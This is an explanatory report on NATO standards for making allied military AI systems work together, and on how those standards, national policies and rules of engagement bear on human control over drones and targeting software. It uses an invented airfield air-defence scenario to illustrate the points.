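# Interoperability standards for military AI in allied forces, and their effect on human control

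## What allies connect and how NATO standards work

Interoperability standards for military AI are agreed formats, procedures and technical rules that allow armed forces from different countries to use their drones, sensors and AI software together. NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, writes many of them for its 32 member countries. Each member buys its own equipment and approves it under its own rules, so the commander of a multinational force may have a drone from one country, a radar from another and the software that links them from a third. Before the force uses these systems together, someone has to judge whether people can still direct, limit and stop them. This ability is generally called human control, though governments use several other terms and do not always mean the same thing by them.

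NATO's *Standardization* (2022) dates the alliance's first standards agency to 1951 and gives examples of standards ranging from ammunition sizes and rail gauges to the words troops use with each other. The alliance has issued more than 1,200 standardisation agreements, according to its standardisation office. AI software is harder to standardise in one respect. A cartridge of the agreed size does much the same thing in any rifle built for it, but software that picks out targets can behave differently when it uses data from another country's radar, and its behaviour can change again after an update.

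### Autonomy and decision support

An autonomous system carries out some functions, such as navigation or target selection, without human input at that moment. Ukraine's GARA drone is a fielded example, though how much it does autonomously is unclear. Ukrainian forces use this fixed-wing, vertical-takeoff aircraft to scout, correct artillery fire and strike. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from ICDS, a research institute in Tallinn, says the drone has AI features but does not list them, and its photograph shows a soldier operating the drone with a remote controller. Autonomy belongs to individual functions rather than to whole machines. A drone may hold its course by itself but leave every strike to its operator, so the word "autonomous" on a data sheet does not show which functions run without human input.

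A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions while a person formally decides. Ukraine also makes wide use of one of these, called Delta. According to *NATO's digital arsenal*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), Delta combines drone footage, radar returns and intercepted signals in data centres to find patterns that no single operator could see. Ukrainian forces use the result to direct artillery and drone strikes, run air defence and evacuate the wounded. Delta is also a command-and-control system, meaning the software and links that commanders use to see the situation and direct forces. A person still gives the order, but if software has already chosen which few of several thousand radar returns deserve attention, it has done much of the selecting before that person looks at the screen.

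### The three sides of interoperability

Interoperability is the ability of forces from different nations to operate together. *Measuring Interoperability Within NATO* (Deni, MacLeod and colleagues, 2025) describes the three sides of interoperability that the alliance distinguishes.

The technical side concerns equipment. If French observers cannot send the position of an enemy formation in a form that Spanish gunners can use, the shells miss the enemy or hit friendly troops. Units in the field often describe this side as the hardest to fix. ECFR gives an example from industry in which a French radar may be unable to pass raw readings to an Israeli command-and-control system because their manufacturers wrote different proprietary software.

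The procedural side consists of shared doctrine, procedures and vocabulary. Deni and colleagues point out that when allies have different expectations of who may authorise a strike, an operation can stall without good reason or go ahead without proper authority. Even a perfect data link would not prevent this. The human side consists of trust, language and habit, including whether a subordinate feels able to question an order. This matters for AI because an officer who doubts another country's software must be willing to say so under time pressure.

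NATO grades interoperability from 0 to 3. At level 1, "deconflicted", forces share an area and a goal but interact little. At level 2 they work together without prohibitive barriers, and at level 3 they share networks, procedures and language. A higher level is not always better. Deni and colleagues note that forces delivering disaster relief may need only level 1, and someone assessing a mix of systems can likewise decide not to connect two of them. They will have little information to consult, however, because NATO has no common tool for measuring interoperability and the data from its exercises follow no standard format.

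Interchangeability, a stricter requirement, is the ability to swap one ally's item for another's and use it safely with the same or similar effect. Two drones that work with the same command-and-control system may still not be interchangeable if one circles when it loses its link and the other flies home.

### The Ankara commitment

At their Ankara summit on 8 July 2026, NATO leaders declared that they were "developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models". A warfighting cloud is shared computing and data storage that headquarters and units reach over military networks. "Interoperable" here describes the cloud. The leaders promised to adopt AI models, but not to make one ally's models work with another's, so ECFR goes beyond the text when it reads the pledge as covering drones and AI models as well.

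NATO aims to use the cloud to move data across the whole alliance and out to the units that need it by 2030, according to Nathan Anderson, digital policy adviser at the US Mission to NATO. His account appears in *NATO and EDA Eye 2030 Deadline for Cloud, AI and Emerging Technology* (2026), a report from AFCEA, a military communications association. Under the federated design, the 32 allies and NATO itself would connect their clouds, while each nation kept authority over its own data. When the report was published, NATO had moved its unclassified work to the cloud and was still moving the restricted and secret levels.

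Some of the AI is already in place. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that NATO's operational command had picked the Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir, to provide AI for military intelligence. LeAnne Noelani Howard, writing in the Atlantic Council's *Eleven takeaways from the NATO Summit in Ankara*, expected the cloud and the models to be harder to agree on than the industrial measures announced at the summit. ICDS sees a widening gap between a US government that puts speed first and European governments more concerned with integrating AI safely and accountably, although the allies share NATO principles for responsible use of AI.

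### A drone, a command system and a sensor

In June 2026, Maj. Gen. Dominique Luzeaux, NATO's digital transformation champion, told a conference that NATO must be able to pair a US drone with a German command-and-control system and a French sensor (Defense One, *NATO has 'changed a lot' in four years, transformation leader says*, 2026). The following case adapts that pairing, but its countries, rules and numbers are invented.

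Three allies guard an airfield together. Ally A supplies an armed drone that can attack other drones, Ally B supplies the command-and-control system, and Ally C supplies a radar that turns its echoes into tracks. Each track is a processed report of one object's position, movement and possibly identity. The radar picks up six incoming drones 15 kilometres away, flying at 50 metres per second, so the first will arrive in 300 seconds. A medical helicopter is flying nearby. Ally B's software ranks the six drones and recommends which to attack first, and an officer accepts or refuses. If the officer accepts, Ally A's drone flies out, and its own software follows the target over the last stretch. Each ally has approved its own item after testing it with its own equipment, but nobody has tested the three together.

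The drone threat is real. The Ankara decisions include an agreement to invest over 40 billion dollars in counter-drone capabilities in five years (NATO, 2026). Luzeaux said that NATO tries a different approach in its counter-drone experiments every two or three months. NATO's standards change more slowly than that.

### From proposal to national rule

The directive AAP-03 (NATO, 2022) sets out how NATO develops its standards. Its Edition K was still in use in March 2026, when the Estonian Defence Forces cited it as a basis for their internal guide to handling NATO standards, *NATO standardimisdokumentide menetlemise juhend Kaitseväes* (2026).

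Suppose Ally C wants a common format for tracks. Any interested party may make a proposal, which must state the subject, the need and its effect on interoperability, a suggested solution and the urgency. The proposal goes to a tasking authority, a senior NATO committee that can assign work to specialist groups. The committee's staff then ask every ally whether the need is real and whether it is willing and able to help meet it. If the answers are discouraging, the proposal goes no further. Needs that come from the top, for instance from a summit, skip this step. The allies have already endorsed them, so the committee cannot reject them and decides only who does the work, how and when. The Ankara pledge on the cloud could qualify as such a need.

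Next the committee approves a written task that names a working group, a custodian to produce the drafts, a target date and the conditions under which NATO will issue the result. Before drafting, the working group must look for a suitable standard from outside NATO, then for a NATO standard it could modify, then for a civil standards body willing to develop one jointly. Luzeaux described the same preference for civilian and commercial standards more bluntly: "adopt them, not adapt them". If the group finds nothing suitable, the custodian circulates drafts until the group agrees on a final one. If the group doesn't agree by the target date, the committee can approve the latest draft anyway, send it back with new guidance or drop the task.

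A technical standard needs a covering document, which for interoperability is a NATO standardisation agreement (STANAG). The standard describes the format, and the STANAG records the nations' agreement to implement it.

During the ratification stage that follows, each ally works out what equipment, software changes and training the standard would require, and whether any national limitation would hinder adoption. The ally then gives one of six replies.

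| Reply | What it means | Counts towards issuing the STANAG |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifying and implementing | Full agreement, with a timescale | Yes |
| Ratifying and implementing, with reservations | General agreement and a timescale, with stated exceptions | Yes |
| Ratifying, future implementation | Full agreement, no timescale | Yes |
| Ratifying, future implementation, with reservations | General agreement, stated exceptions, no timescale | Yes |
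| Not ratifying | Disagreement, or inability to implement | No |
| Not participating | No involvement, no staff to study the text, or no wish to take part | No |

A reservation names the parts of the standard that an ally does not intend to implement, or not in full. As the table shows, a reply with reservations and no date counts as much toward the STANAG's threshold as an unqualified promise. Ally A could ratify the track format except for the field that gives an object's identity, and its reply would still count. Someone in the field therefore learns very little from a list of ratifying nations and would need to read the reservations, which NATO asks allies only to "periodically review".

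Promulgation is the formal issue of the document. It requires no fixed number of ratifications. The committee sets the conditions for each standard and may consider which allies contribute most to the capability concerned. Once those conditions are met and no ally has objected, the NATO Standardization Office gives the allies ten working days to break silence, meaning to raise an objection. If none does, the office's director signs the letter of promulgation. A refusal to ratify counts as an abstention and does not by itself hold up promulgation. If even one ally explicitly objects within the time allowed for ratification, the process stops and the papers go back to the committee.

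An ally that agrees to a standard still has to write it into its own specifications, purchase contracts, manuals and courses, and the time this takes varies. A bulletin from the Czech Ministry of Defence records a decision of 2 September 2025 to accede to a STANAG on intelligence doctrine and implement it by 31 August 2026. The Czechs accepted an agreement on first-aid training two weeks later, with an implementation date of October 2027. Individual services also have their own procedures. The US Department of the Air Force, for example, has an instruction for developing, ratifying and implementing such agreements.

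NATO reviews each standard at least every five years, and a major change requires a new edition and a new round of ratification. In exceptional cases, an urgently needed standard can go through a fast track with shorter deadlines. It still requires consensus, but the absence of any objection is enough for promulgation, and the first review comes within two years.

### Who can compel an ally

NATO's other covering document is the STANREC, a standardisation recommendation. It lists useful practices, applies only to equipment and is not binding. Allies approve it by raising no objection. Under the directive, standards that aim at interoperability belong in a STANAG, and a STANREC is for activity "unrelated to interoperability". This restricts the use of STANRECs for early guidance on AI, though they otherwise seem well suited to it because few governments would want to bind themselves. The drafters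 of a shared test method for allied drones, for example, would have to present it as general good practice, not as a condition for working together. A committee can convert a STANREC into a STANAG later, but this requires a fresh ratification.

The STANAG is the stronger document, but it is weaker than its language suggests. Allies "shall" implement standards in line with their ratification replies. If an ally fails to, the committees may take action to "encourage" it. An ally that cannot do what it promised is to update its reply, so the procedure ultimately secures an accurate record of what each ally will implement. NATO's own bodies have less freedom because they must implement the relevant standards without ratifying them. The Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO* calls the whole system "basically voluntary", and adds that states can agree to make particular standards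 mandatory.

NATO has more leverage when nations join an operation. Its *Alliance Digital Strategy* (2026) is normally advisory for nations but becomes mandatory when they join the federated networks used in NATO-led operations. National digital systems must meet agreed interoperability standards if they serve forces assigned to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who commands NATO's operations. The same commander runs an evaluation programme that uses NATO standards to judge whether a unit can do its job. NATO can therefore keep Ally B's command-and-control system off the network, but it cannot make Ally B rewrite it, and a commander short of equipment may be reluctant to turn it away. The strategy also applies to information and communications services. An ally could comply with it fully and still decide alone how its drone behaves after losing its link.

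### Conformity and assurance

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system behaves as required in its stated use. Conformity to a standard is narrower, and NATO does not require proof even of that. When allies report on implementation, they "may consider" several questions, including whether anyone has certified an item by testing it against the standard.

Suppose that everyone in the airfield case has passed those tests, but the radar now mistakes the medical helicopter for a seventh hostile drone. Its message has every field in the right order, each with a permitted value. Ally B's system reads it without error and recommends an attack, the officer agrees, and Ally A's drone acknowledges the order. All three items have conformed to the format, which governs how a message labels an object as hostile but not whether that label is correct.

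Evidence of safe behaviour would have to come from elsewhere. It would need to show how often this radar mislabels slow, low-flying aircraft, what Ally B's software does with a doubtful identity, whether the officer sees the doubt in time to act on it, and whether the drone will break off when told to. Some of this evidence can come only from the combined system. Ally A may have tested its drone with a national radar that makes fewer or different mistakes, in which case its approval was sound for that combination but does not carry over to this one. An assurance requirement specifies what evidence of this sort a system must have before a force may use it.

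Conformity remains part of that evidence, since a drone that cannot read a stop order will not stop. NATO tests connections every year at CWIX, an exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland, where engineers and operators connect command-and-control systems and fix the problems they find. *Interoperability is the Human and Digital Foundation of NATO’s Military Power* (2026), from Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that develops future capabilities, warns against leaving interoperability to a final compliance check on a finished system, because fixing it then is slower and costs more. The same is true of assurance. Assurance also depends on evidence that a system behaves "as required", and the three allies at the airfield may not require the same thing of the officer who approves the attack.

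## Finding out what each ally means by human control

Governments describe that officer's role in many terms. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, list nine nouns, among them "control", "judgment", "supervision" and "agency", and adjectives such as "meaningful", "appropriate" and "sufficient". The best-known combination is "meaningful human control", which the organisation Article 36 popularised. An ally can use any of these terms without telling its partners whether a person will look at each target. To find that out, an assessor has to read the national policy to work out what it permits, then ask about the particular system.

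### The American rule

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and attacking targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

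The word "appropriate" has lacked a clear definition, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The directive could therefore allow a weapon to pick its own targets after a commander has switched it on, provided it meets the directive's other requirements. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

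One of those requirements is that senior officials review some autonomous weapons. Allies cannot easily tell how much effect this review has. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review, and by October 2023 the department would not say whether any had gone through it.

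On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. An ally assessing an American weapon should therefore ask which edition it was approved under. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires military AI to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Because corrective action can come after a wrong strike, a system could meet this definition even if nobody had time to prevent the strike.

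Some members of Congress worried about the speed of the revision. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new text would prevent attacks on friendly troops, and warned that an incident could lead other countries to restrict or revoke American access, basing or overflight rights. Host countries can take these steps even though they have no vote on the directive.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) draws a harsher conclusion, treating an earlier dispute as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The AI company Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens, and the Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February 2026. Because the dispute was about a supplier's terms and the 2023 directive stayed in force throughout,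 it is better evidence of the Pentagon's attitude than of its rules.

The American categories can also mislead an ally that relies on them alone. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. A partner would want to know who can change those rules, and whether it would be told if they changed.

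*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition, although the software that commands the drones may select the targets. CSIS would apply the definition to any agent, in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In the airfield case, Ally B's ranking software would fall outside this wider definition as long as an officer really decides. If the officer accepts every recommendation unread, the software differs very little from the systems that CSIS wants to include.

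### The British wording and the disputed phrase

Boardman and McNeish quote Britain's Ministry of Defence as opposing systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". The ministry says the level of control may vary with the context and the system, but it considers the ability to exercise human judgement over outcomes "essential". A system's lifecycle includes its design, testing and user training, so limits that engineers and commanders set in advance can count as involvement. Like the American directive, this wording doesn't require a person to approve each attack as it happens. It goes further than the directive by naming a class of systems that Britain will not create or use.

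Two allies could therefore run identical drones with the same settings, or run them quite differently, and still each comply with its own policy. The Cove, an Australian Army website, identifies three policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners and one body of law underlying them all. That shared law matters, but an assessor can't learn from it whether the officer sees a target before the drone launches.

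For a German or French system, the assessor needs that government's own text, preferably in the original language, because translation can hide or create differences in meaning. The French *contrôle*, for instance, often means checking something rather than steering it.

Neither the American nor the British formula contains the exact phrase "meaningful human control", but the wording alone doesn't show that both governments reject the idea. British policy uses the phrase "suitable levels of human control" and applies "meaningful" to "involvement" instead. Several governments have objected at the United Nations that "meaningful human control" is too ambiguous for law or policy, which is a complaint about drafting. When someone reports that an ally rejects meaningful human control, it is useful to ask whether the ally dislikes the words or refuses a specific duty, such as live approval of every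 target.

The UN talks had not settled the matter by the spring of 2026. The Congressional Research Service reported in March that governments still had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons for international use. The UN's expert group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). The new phrase combines the Americans' "judgment" with "context-appropriate", the adjective the British prefer. That may make it easier for negotiators to accept, but an assessor can learn no more from it than from the older phrases.

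### NATO's research on control

NATO's Science and Technology Organization, through which member and partner nations do research together, has tried to make the idea more practical. Its report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025 and came out on 14 January 2026. The title uses the disputed phrase "meaningful human control", but the document is a research report and does not bind any ally.

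The report's introduction divides control in three ways: by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), by whom (one person or several), and by whether it is direct or indirect. An earlier NATO team, whose work Boardman and McNeish describe, had asked what the person in charge needs, and named six things:

- freedom to choose among the available courses of action
- the ability to change the system's behaviour, live or by setting limits in advance
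- time to take in information, decide and intervene
- an accurate enough understanding of the situation
- an understanding of the system, including where its information comes from and how good it is
- the ability to predict what the system will do in different circumstances

Each item is a matter of degree. The officer at the airfield can refuse a recommendation, and so has some freedom of choice, but may have no idea how often Ally C's radar mislabels helicopters. The officer scores badly on the fifth item because another country holds that information.

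The NATO group's working description of control is also stricter than the White House definition. It requires that people be able to make informed choices "in sufficient time" to bring about a wanted effect or prevent an unwanted one, so being able to switch a system off only after it has hit the helicopter would not be enough.

The 2026 report identifies 17 possible methods for keeping control. They range from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness and training for whole organisations, according to Nordic Defence Sector. The group uses a holistic bow-tie model to show how the methods affect one another. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues set out this model in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (2024). It links the person and machine to the organisation around them, then to society, and finally to larger systems such as the Earth and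 space, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*.

The airfield example shows why the levels matter. A clearer screen would help the officer at the level of person and machine, but it would help much less if the officer's own headquarters had assigned one person to each shift, or if Ally C's government had classified the radar's error rates. An engineer who looked only at the screen would miss both causes.

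The model helps an assessor find such causes, but it doesn't set a threshold for how much control is enough. The group stresses that there is no universal solution and hopes that others will develop the 17 methods further. An ally could apply several of these methods and still leave its officer too little time.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues, who work in Australia, think "meaningful human control" is the wrong goal for armed forces. In their view, it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage them closely. They propose "meaningful human command" instead.

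The proposal builds on mission command, in which a leader states the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and subordinates decide how to get there. NATO has adopted this as its overall philosophy of command. Hepworth and colleagues would extend it, with adjustments, to machines. As one person takes charge of more machines, and the machines do more on their own, that person's work becomes more like a commander's than an operator's. The idea has practical appeal for a force that expects an enemy to jam its radio links, because a drone that needs constant instructions is useless once the link fails.

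The criticism fits some versions of meaningful human control better than others. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) defends the older concept without asking for close management. It distinguishes real-time control from prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises. Prior control gives people more time to think than real-time control does, but less information about the situation in which the machine will act. The paper recommends settling as much as possible in advance while keeping the ability to make late changes.

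The two camps therefore agree that a person may set limits and let the machine work within them, but they differ over how much the machine may interpret. Van Diggelen and colleagues hold that people must make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects human values, and that a machine may only carry such decisions out. A guided torpedo meets this requirement because someone chose its target before launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship is harder to judge, as is an uncrewed boat ordered to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that the boundary is unclear and depends on expert judgement.

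Mission command poses a similar difficulty. It relies on trust, shared understanding and initiative, and Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet several of its principles. A commander can ask a lieutenant to repeat the plan back and correct any misunderstanding. Software may also give a fluent answer, but that answer may not predict what it will do. Allies that adopted the term "command" would still have to compare their rules, because Western armed forces that all profess mission command practise it in considerably different ways.

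For the airfield, the older concept has one clear advantage, which is that it leads an assessor to ask which decision the drone's software makes on the last stretch, and the assessor can check the answer. The command concept better describes the officer's job when dozens of drones are in the air. An assessor can use both, as long as each ally says exactly what it has delegated.

### Ten seconds per target

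Human approval is the safeguard that governments most often promise. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that it may not be enough, because AI increasingly finds and recommends targets and leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The concern applies to decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons.

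Diplomats at the UN talks call the result "nominal human control", meaning that a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy and has little or no real influence. That person can also be blamed for a badly designed system. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that suddenly returns control in a dangerous situation to a driver who was never in a position to deal with it.

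An example shows when an officer gets close to this position. Suppose a radar first detects eight drones 6 kilometres away, approaching at 50 metres per second, so they will arrive in 120 seconds. The sensors and software need 20 seconds to build the tracks and rank them, and the defenders must keep the last 20 seconds, when the drones cross the final kilometre, for the interception. This leaves 80 seconds for decisions, or 10 seconds per drone if one officer checks them in turn.

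In general, the time per target is

*operators × [(detection distance − last stretch) ÷ speed − processing time] ÷ number of targets*

The formula assumes that the drones arrive together and that operators share the targets evenly. It also shows which improvements help most.

| Change to the example | Total decision time per operator | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 s | 10 s |
| Software takes 10 s instead of 20 s | 90 s | 11 s |
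| Two operators instead of one | 80 s | 20 s |
| Radar sees the drones at 12 km | 200 s | 25 s |
| Drones fly at 100 m/s | 30 s | 4 s |

Faster software barely helps the officer, even though speed is a common reason for buying it. A second operator or an earlier warning helps far more. In the original airfield case, where the radar detects six drones at 15 kilometres, the same calculation gives the officer 43 seconds for each drone.

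In ten seconds, an officer may be able to read a label and press a button, but is unlikely to have time to call the control tower and ask whether a medical helicopter is due. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, one officer can examine only four of the eight drones. For the other four, the force can bring in a second officer, risk letting them through, accept recommendations nobody has examined, or give approval in advance.

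Boardman and McNeish acknowledge that live supervision sometimes cannot work, such as when communications are jammed, there are too many systems for the available people, the information is too complex to absorb, or close-in defences must react too quickly. Prior control may then be the only option. A commander can limit where, when and against what a system acts, program its responses to particular situations and set conditions under which it must abort. At the airfield, the commander might approve attacks on small, low-flying drones in one sector for ten minutes and keep the helicopter's route out of that sector. This could give people more real influence than eight hurried approvals, although it would fail if the helicopter changed course.

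NATO's plan for its eastern border, the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, will test this choice. It calls for sensors and drones along 3,500 kilometres facing Russia and Belarus, with AI to help detect and track threats. Human operators will have the final say on whether a drone can strike, according to TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*. Maj. Ben Schiff, the US Army officer who manages the project's data system, said people will decide what the drones do but not necessarily fly them, because "we don't have a million pilots".

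The shortage of drone crews is real. CSIS finds that one small attack drone in Ukraine typically takes a team of three to six people, including a commander who decides on the strike. But an alliance with too few people to fly its drones may also have too few to examine their targets. In a mass attack, an operator with 10 seconds per target would still make the final decision, so the stated limit would formally be met. An ally would need the staffing and detection ranges to judge whether the limit had any practical effect.

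More time doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes authorising fire on the wrong position in Afghanistan after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all indicated that the enemy was there. Ramos still wants a person to make the lethal decision in close ground combat, but thinks software could have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports. A decision-support system would put this into practice if it showed the officer why a target might be a helicopter, instead of showing only a ranked list.

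A force cannot tell from approval records alone whether its officers rely too much on the software. An officer who accepts 50 recommendations in a row may have excellent software, or may have stopped checking. The force can find out in an exercise by mixing wrong recommendations in with right ones and counting how many of the wrong ones officers reject when given 10, 20 and 40 seconds for each recommendation.

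### A declaration that allies can compare

Once an assessor knows what to ask, each ally can declare its answers to the same questions about its own system. Such a declaration has some official support. British policy already calls for a clear and consistent account of how people exercise control and where that control ends. Arms Control Today reported that in July 2026 a US Senate panel approved rules that would require operator supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. These rules are still proposals, but they turn "appropriate levels of human judgment" into features that a partner could inspect. Allies would also need to state the limits of each deployment, such as target type, area and time.

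The table shows what two of the allies at the airfield might declare. The answers are invented.

| Question | Ally A's armed drone | Ally B's command-and-control system |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves an attack? | An officer from Ally A | Whoever is on duty at the console |
| At what stage? | Before each launch | Target by target, or as a group if more than four approach together |
| On what information? | A track and a camera image | A track, an identity label and a ranking |
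| With how much time per target? | At least 20 seconds | No minimum |
| Against which targets? | Uncrewed aircraft only | Anything with a hostile label |
| In what area? | Within 5 km of the airfield | Within 15 km of the airfield |
| How long does an approval last? | Two minutes | Until the shift ends |
| Who can stop an attack? | Ally A's officer, until 5 seconds before impact | The console officer can cancel a recommendation but cannot recall a drone |
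| What could the system do in another mode? | Choose its own targets, which a national order forbids | Send attack orders without an officer, if someone unlocks the setting |

Both governments could truthfully say that a human approves every attack. The last row covers weapons that are semi-autonomous only by order. The rows on targets and area matter because the same software can be acceptable in one place and not in another. Ramos argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, but not in a city street, where a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos writes from experience of ground combat, and the distinction is a sensible starting point, but a medical helicopter is flying over the airfield, so "air targets" would be too broad a category for an ally to declare.

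Ally C must also fill in a declaration, even though its radar doesn't attack anything. It should at least state what it bases its hostile label on and how often that label is wrong.

Comparing the answers reveals three conflicts that the national policies would not have shown. Ally A's officer needs a camera image, but neither the radar nor Ally B's screen provides one. The console officer is most likely to notice that a target is really the helicopter, but only Ally A's officer can recall the drone. The allies could solve these two problems with a camera and a direct line between the officers. The third conflict is over group approval. In an attack by six drones, Ally B's system will offer all six for approval at once, but Ally A forbids its officer to approve them as a group. This conflict is harder to solve, because no change of equipment can settle it until the allies agree whose rule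 applies.

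## Combining different rules of engagement

NATO allies agree on an operation's rules of engagement before it starts. These are orders that set when, where, against whom and on whose authority troops may use force. They often permit less than the law does. A government that may lawfully shoot down a drone can still order its pilots not to, because the wreckage could fall on a town or because it fears a wider war. No NATO order can make an unlawful attack lawful. Rules of engagement have traditionally mattered most in situations short of war, but according to the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024), they have also covered fighting in Afghanistan, in Libya and against Islamic State.

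### How NATO approves its rules

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) describes the procedure for authorising and changing rules of engagement. The North Atlantic Council, where all 32 allies have a seat, authorises the rules when it approves the plan for an operation. A commander at any level may send a reasoned request for a change up the chain of command, but only the Council can grant it. RFE/RL (2025) explains that the Council decides unanimously and the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) then carries out the military side. Each mission has its own rules, which NATO doesn't publish because it wants to keep opponents uncertain.

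Commanders can pass a permission down or hold it back, but they cannot pass on more than the Council has granted. At the airfield, the commander might let the officer at the console approve attacks on uncrewed aircraft but keep the decision on crewed aircraft. If the rules don't let that officer approve attacks on six drones as a group, a request for a change has to go from the airfield up to the Council. The drones arrive in 300 seconds, so the rules must already include any permission the officer might need.

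Governments then alter the rules for their own troops. NATO has few forces of its own, so most units come from national armed forces and bring national caveats, which limit how a coalition commander may use them. In a hypothetical example from RFE/RL, if NATO asked Italian jets to shoot down drones over Poland, someone in Rome would have to agree. Under NATO doctrine, every contingent stays subject to its own country's law on the use of force, and governments may add restrictions or further instructions, though the doctrine calls it imperative that they tell the commander early. Governments can also add caveats during an operation, so any list of them should be dated.

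NATO's rules do not limit the right of people and units to defend themselves against an attack or an imminent attack, but allies interpret that right differently. Some do not allow deadly force to protect property, for instance, and a commander may have to take this into account when choosing guards for a fuel depot. Allies also differ on what counts as "imminent". One ally may treat six drones that are 15 kilometres and five minutes away as an imminent attack, while another may decide to keep watching them.

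The allies accept the doctrine as a NATO standard through STANAG 2490, so they have a standard way to request and change rules of engagement. The rules still vary from mission to mission, and every nation can make exceptions for its own troops.

### Caveats in Afghanistan

The NATO-led force in Afghanistan, ISAF, operated for more than a decade under dozens of caveats that limited which troops could fight, where and how. Defence officials complained that the caveats made command "unnecessarily complicated", according to DroneXL (2026). In RUSI's *NATO agonizes over leaky air defenses while Russian threat grows* (2025), former NATO spokesperson Oana Lungescu recalls that caveats kept troops out of certain places and reserved equipment for certain purposes. At the 2006 Riga summit, the allies relaxed some geographical limits for emergencies, but many other caveats remained.

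Commanders could usually work around a limit of this kind if they knew about it. A general who could not move one country's battalion out of the north could send another country's instead, given a few hours or days, but an air-defence officer with 43 seconds per target does not have time to arrange a substitute.

Some limits in Afghanistan applied to sharing information. When Germany sent Tornado reconnaissance jets in 2007, the parliamentary mandate allowed ISAF to share the results of their flights with Operation Enduring Freedom, the separate American-led counter-terrorism campaign, only where ISAF's own operation or the safety of its troops required it. The German government had recognised that photographs could contribute to a strike. In 2007 people passed on such images, so somebody could in principle check each one against the mandate, but there is no time to do that with a radar that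 updates its tracks every few seconds.

### Drones over the eastern flank

In September 2025, Dutch F-35s shot down several Russian drones over Poland with support from an Italian early-warning aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. NATO's defence plans already gave SACEUR broad authority to act, Lungescu told the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but not every country interpreted the rules of engagement as broadly as Poland did. Italy and Spain, for example, require their pilots to see a target before they act, while other allies accept radar data, according to UNITED24 Media. On a cloudy night, an Italian and a Dutch pilot chasing the same drone could have different orders. Only Italy can decide whether its rule should also cover Italian radar data that guides a Dutch pilot.

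General Alexus Grynkewich, the current SACEUR, has reportedly called for a single air and missile defence system without such caveats. An analyst told Euronews (2025) that the idea of caveats soon disappearing was "far-fetched". Lungescu asked only for "greater clarity" about the limits.

At Ankara in July 2026, the allies agreed to turn the Baltic Air Policing mission into an air defence mission and to move the authority to open fire from national capitals into SACEUR's chain of command, according to Grosswald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said there were no longer any restrictions "preventing the pilot from pressing the button". That overstates the change, because nations may still attach caveats to their own jets. The mission has fired only twice in 22 years. A Romanian F-16 downed a stray drone over Estonia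 on 19 May 2026, and a French Rafale downed another over Latvia on 8 June. Neither case shows what would happen if four nations had to divide up thirty drones arriving at once.

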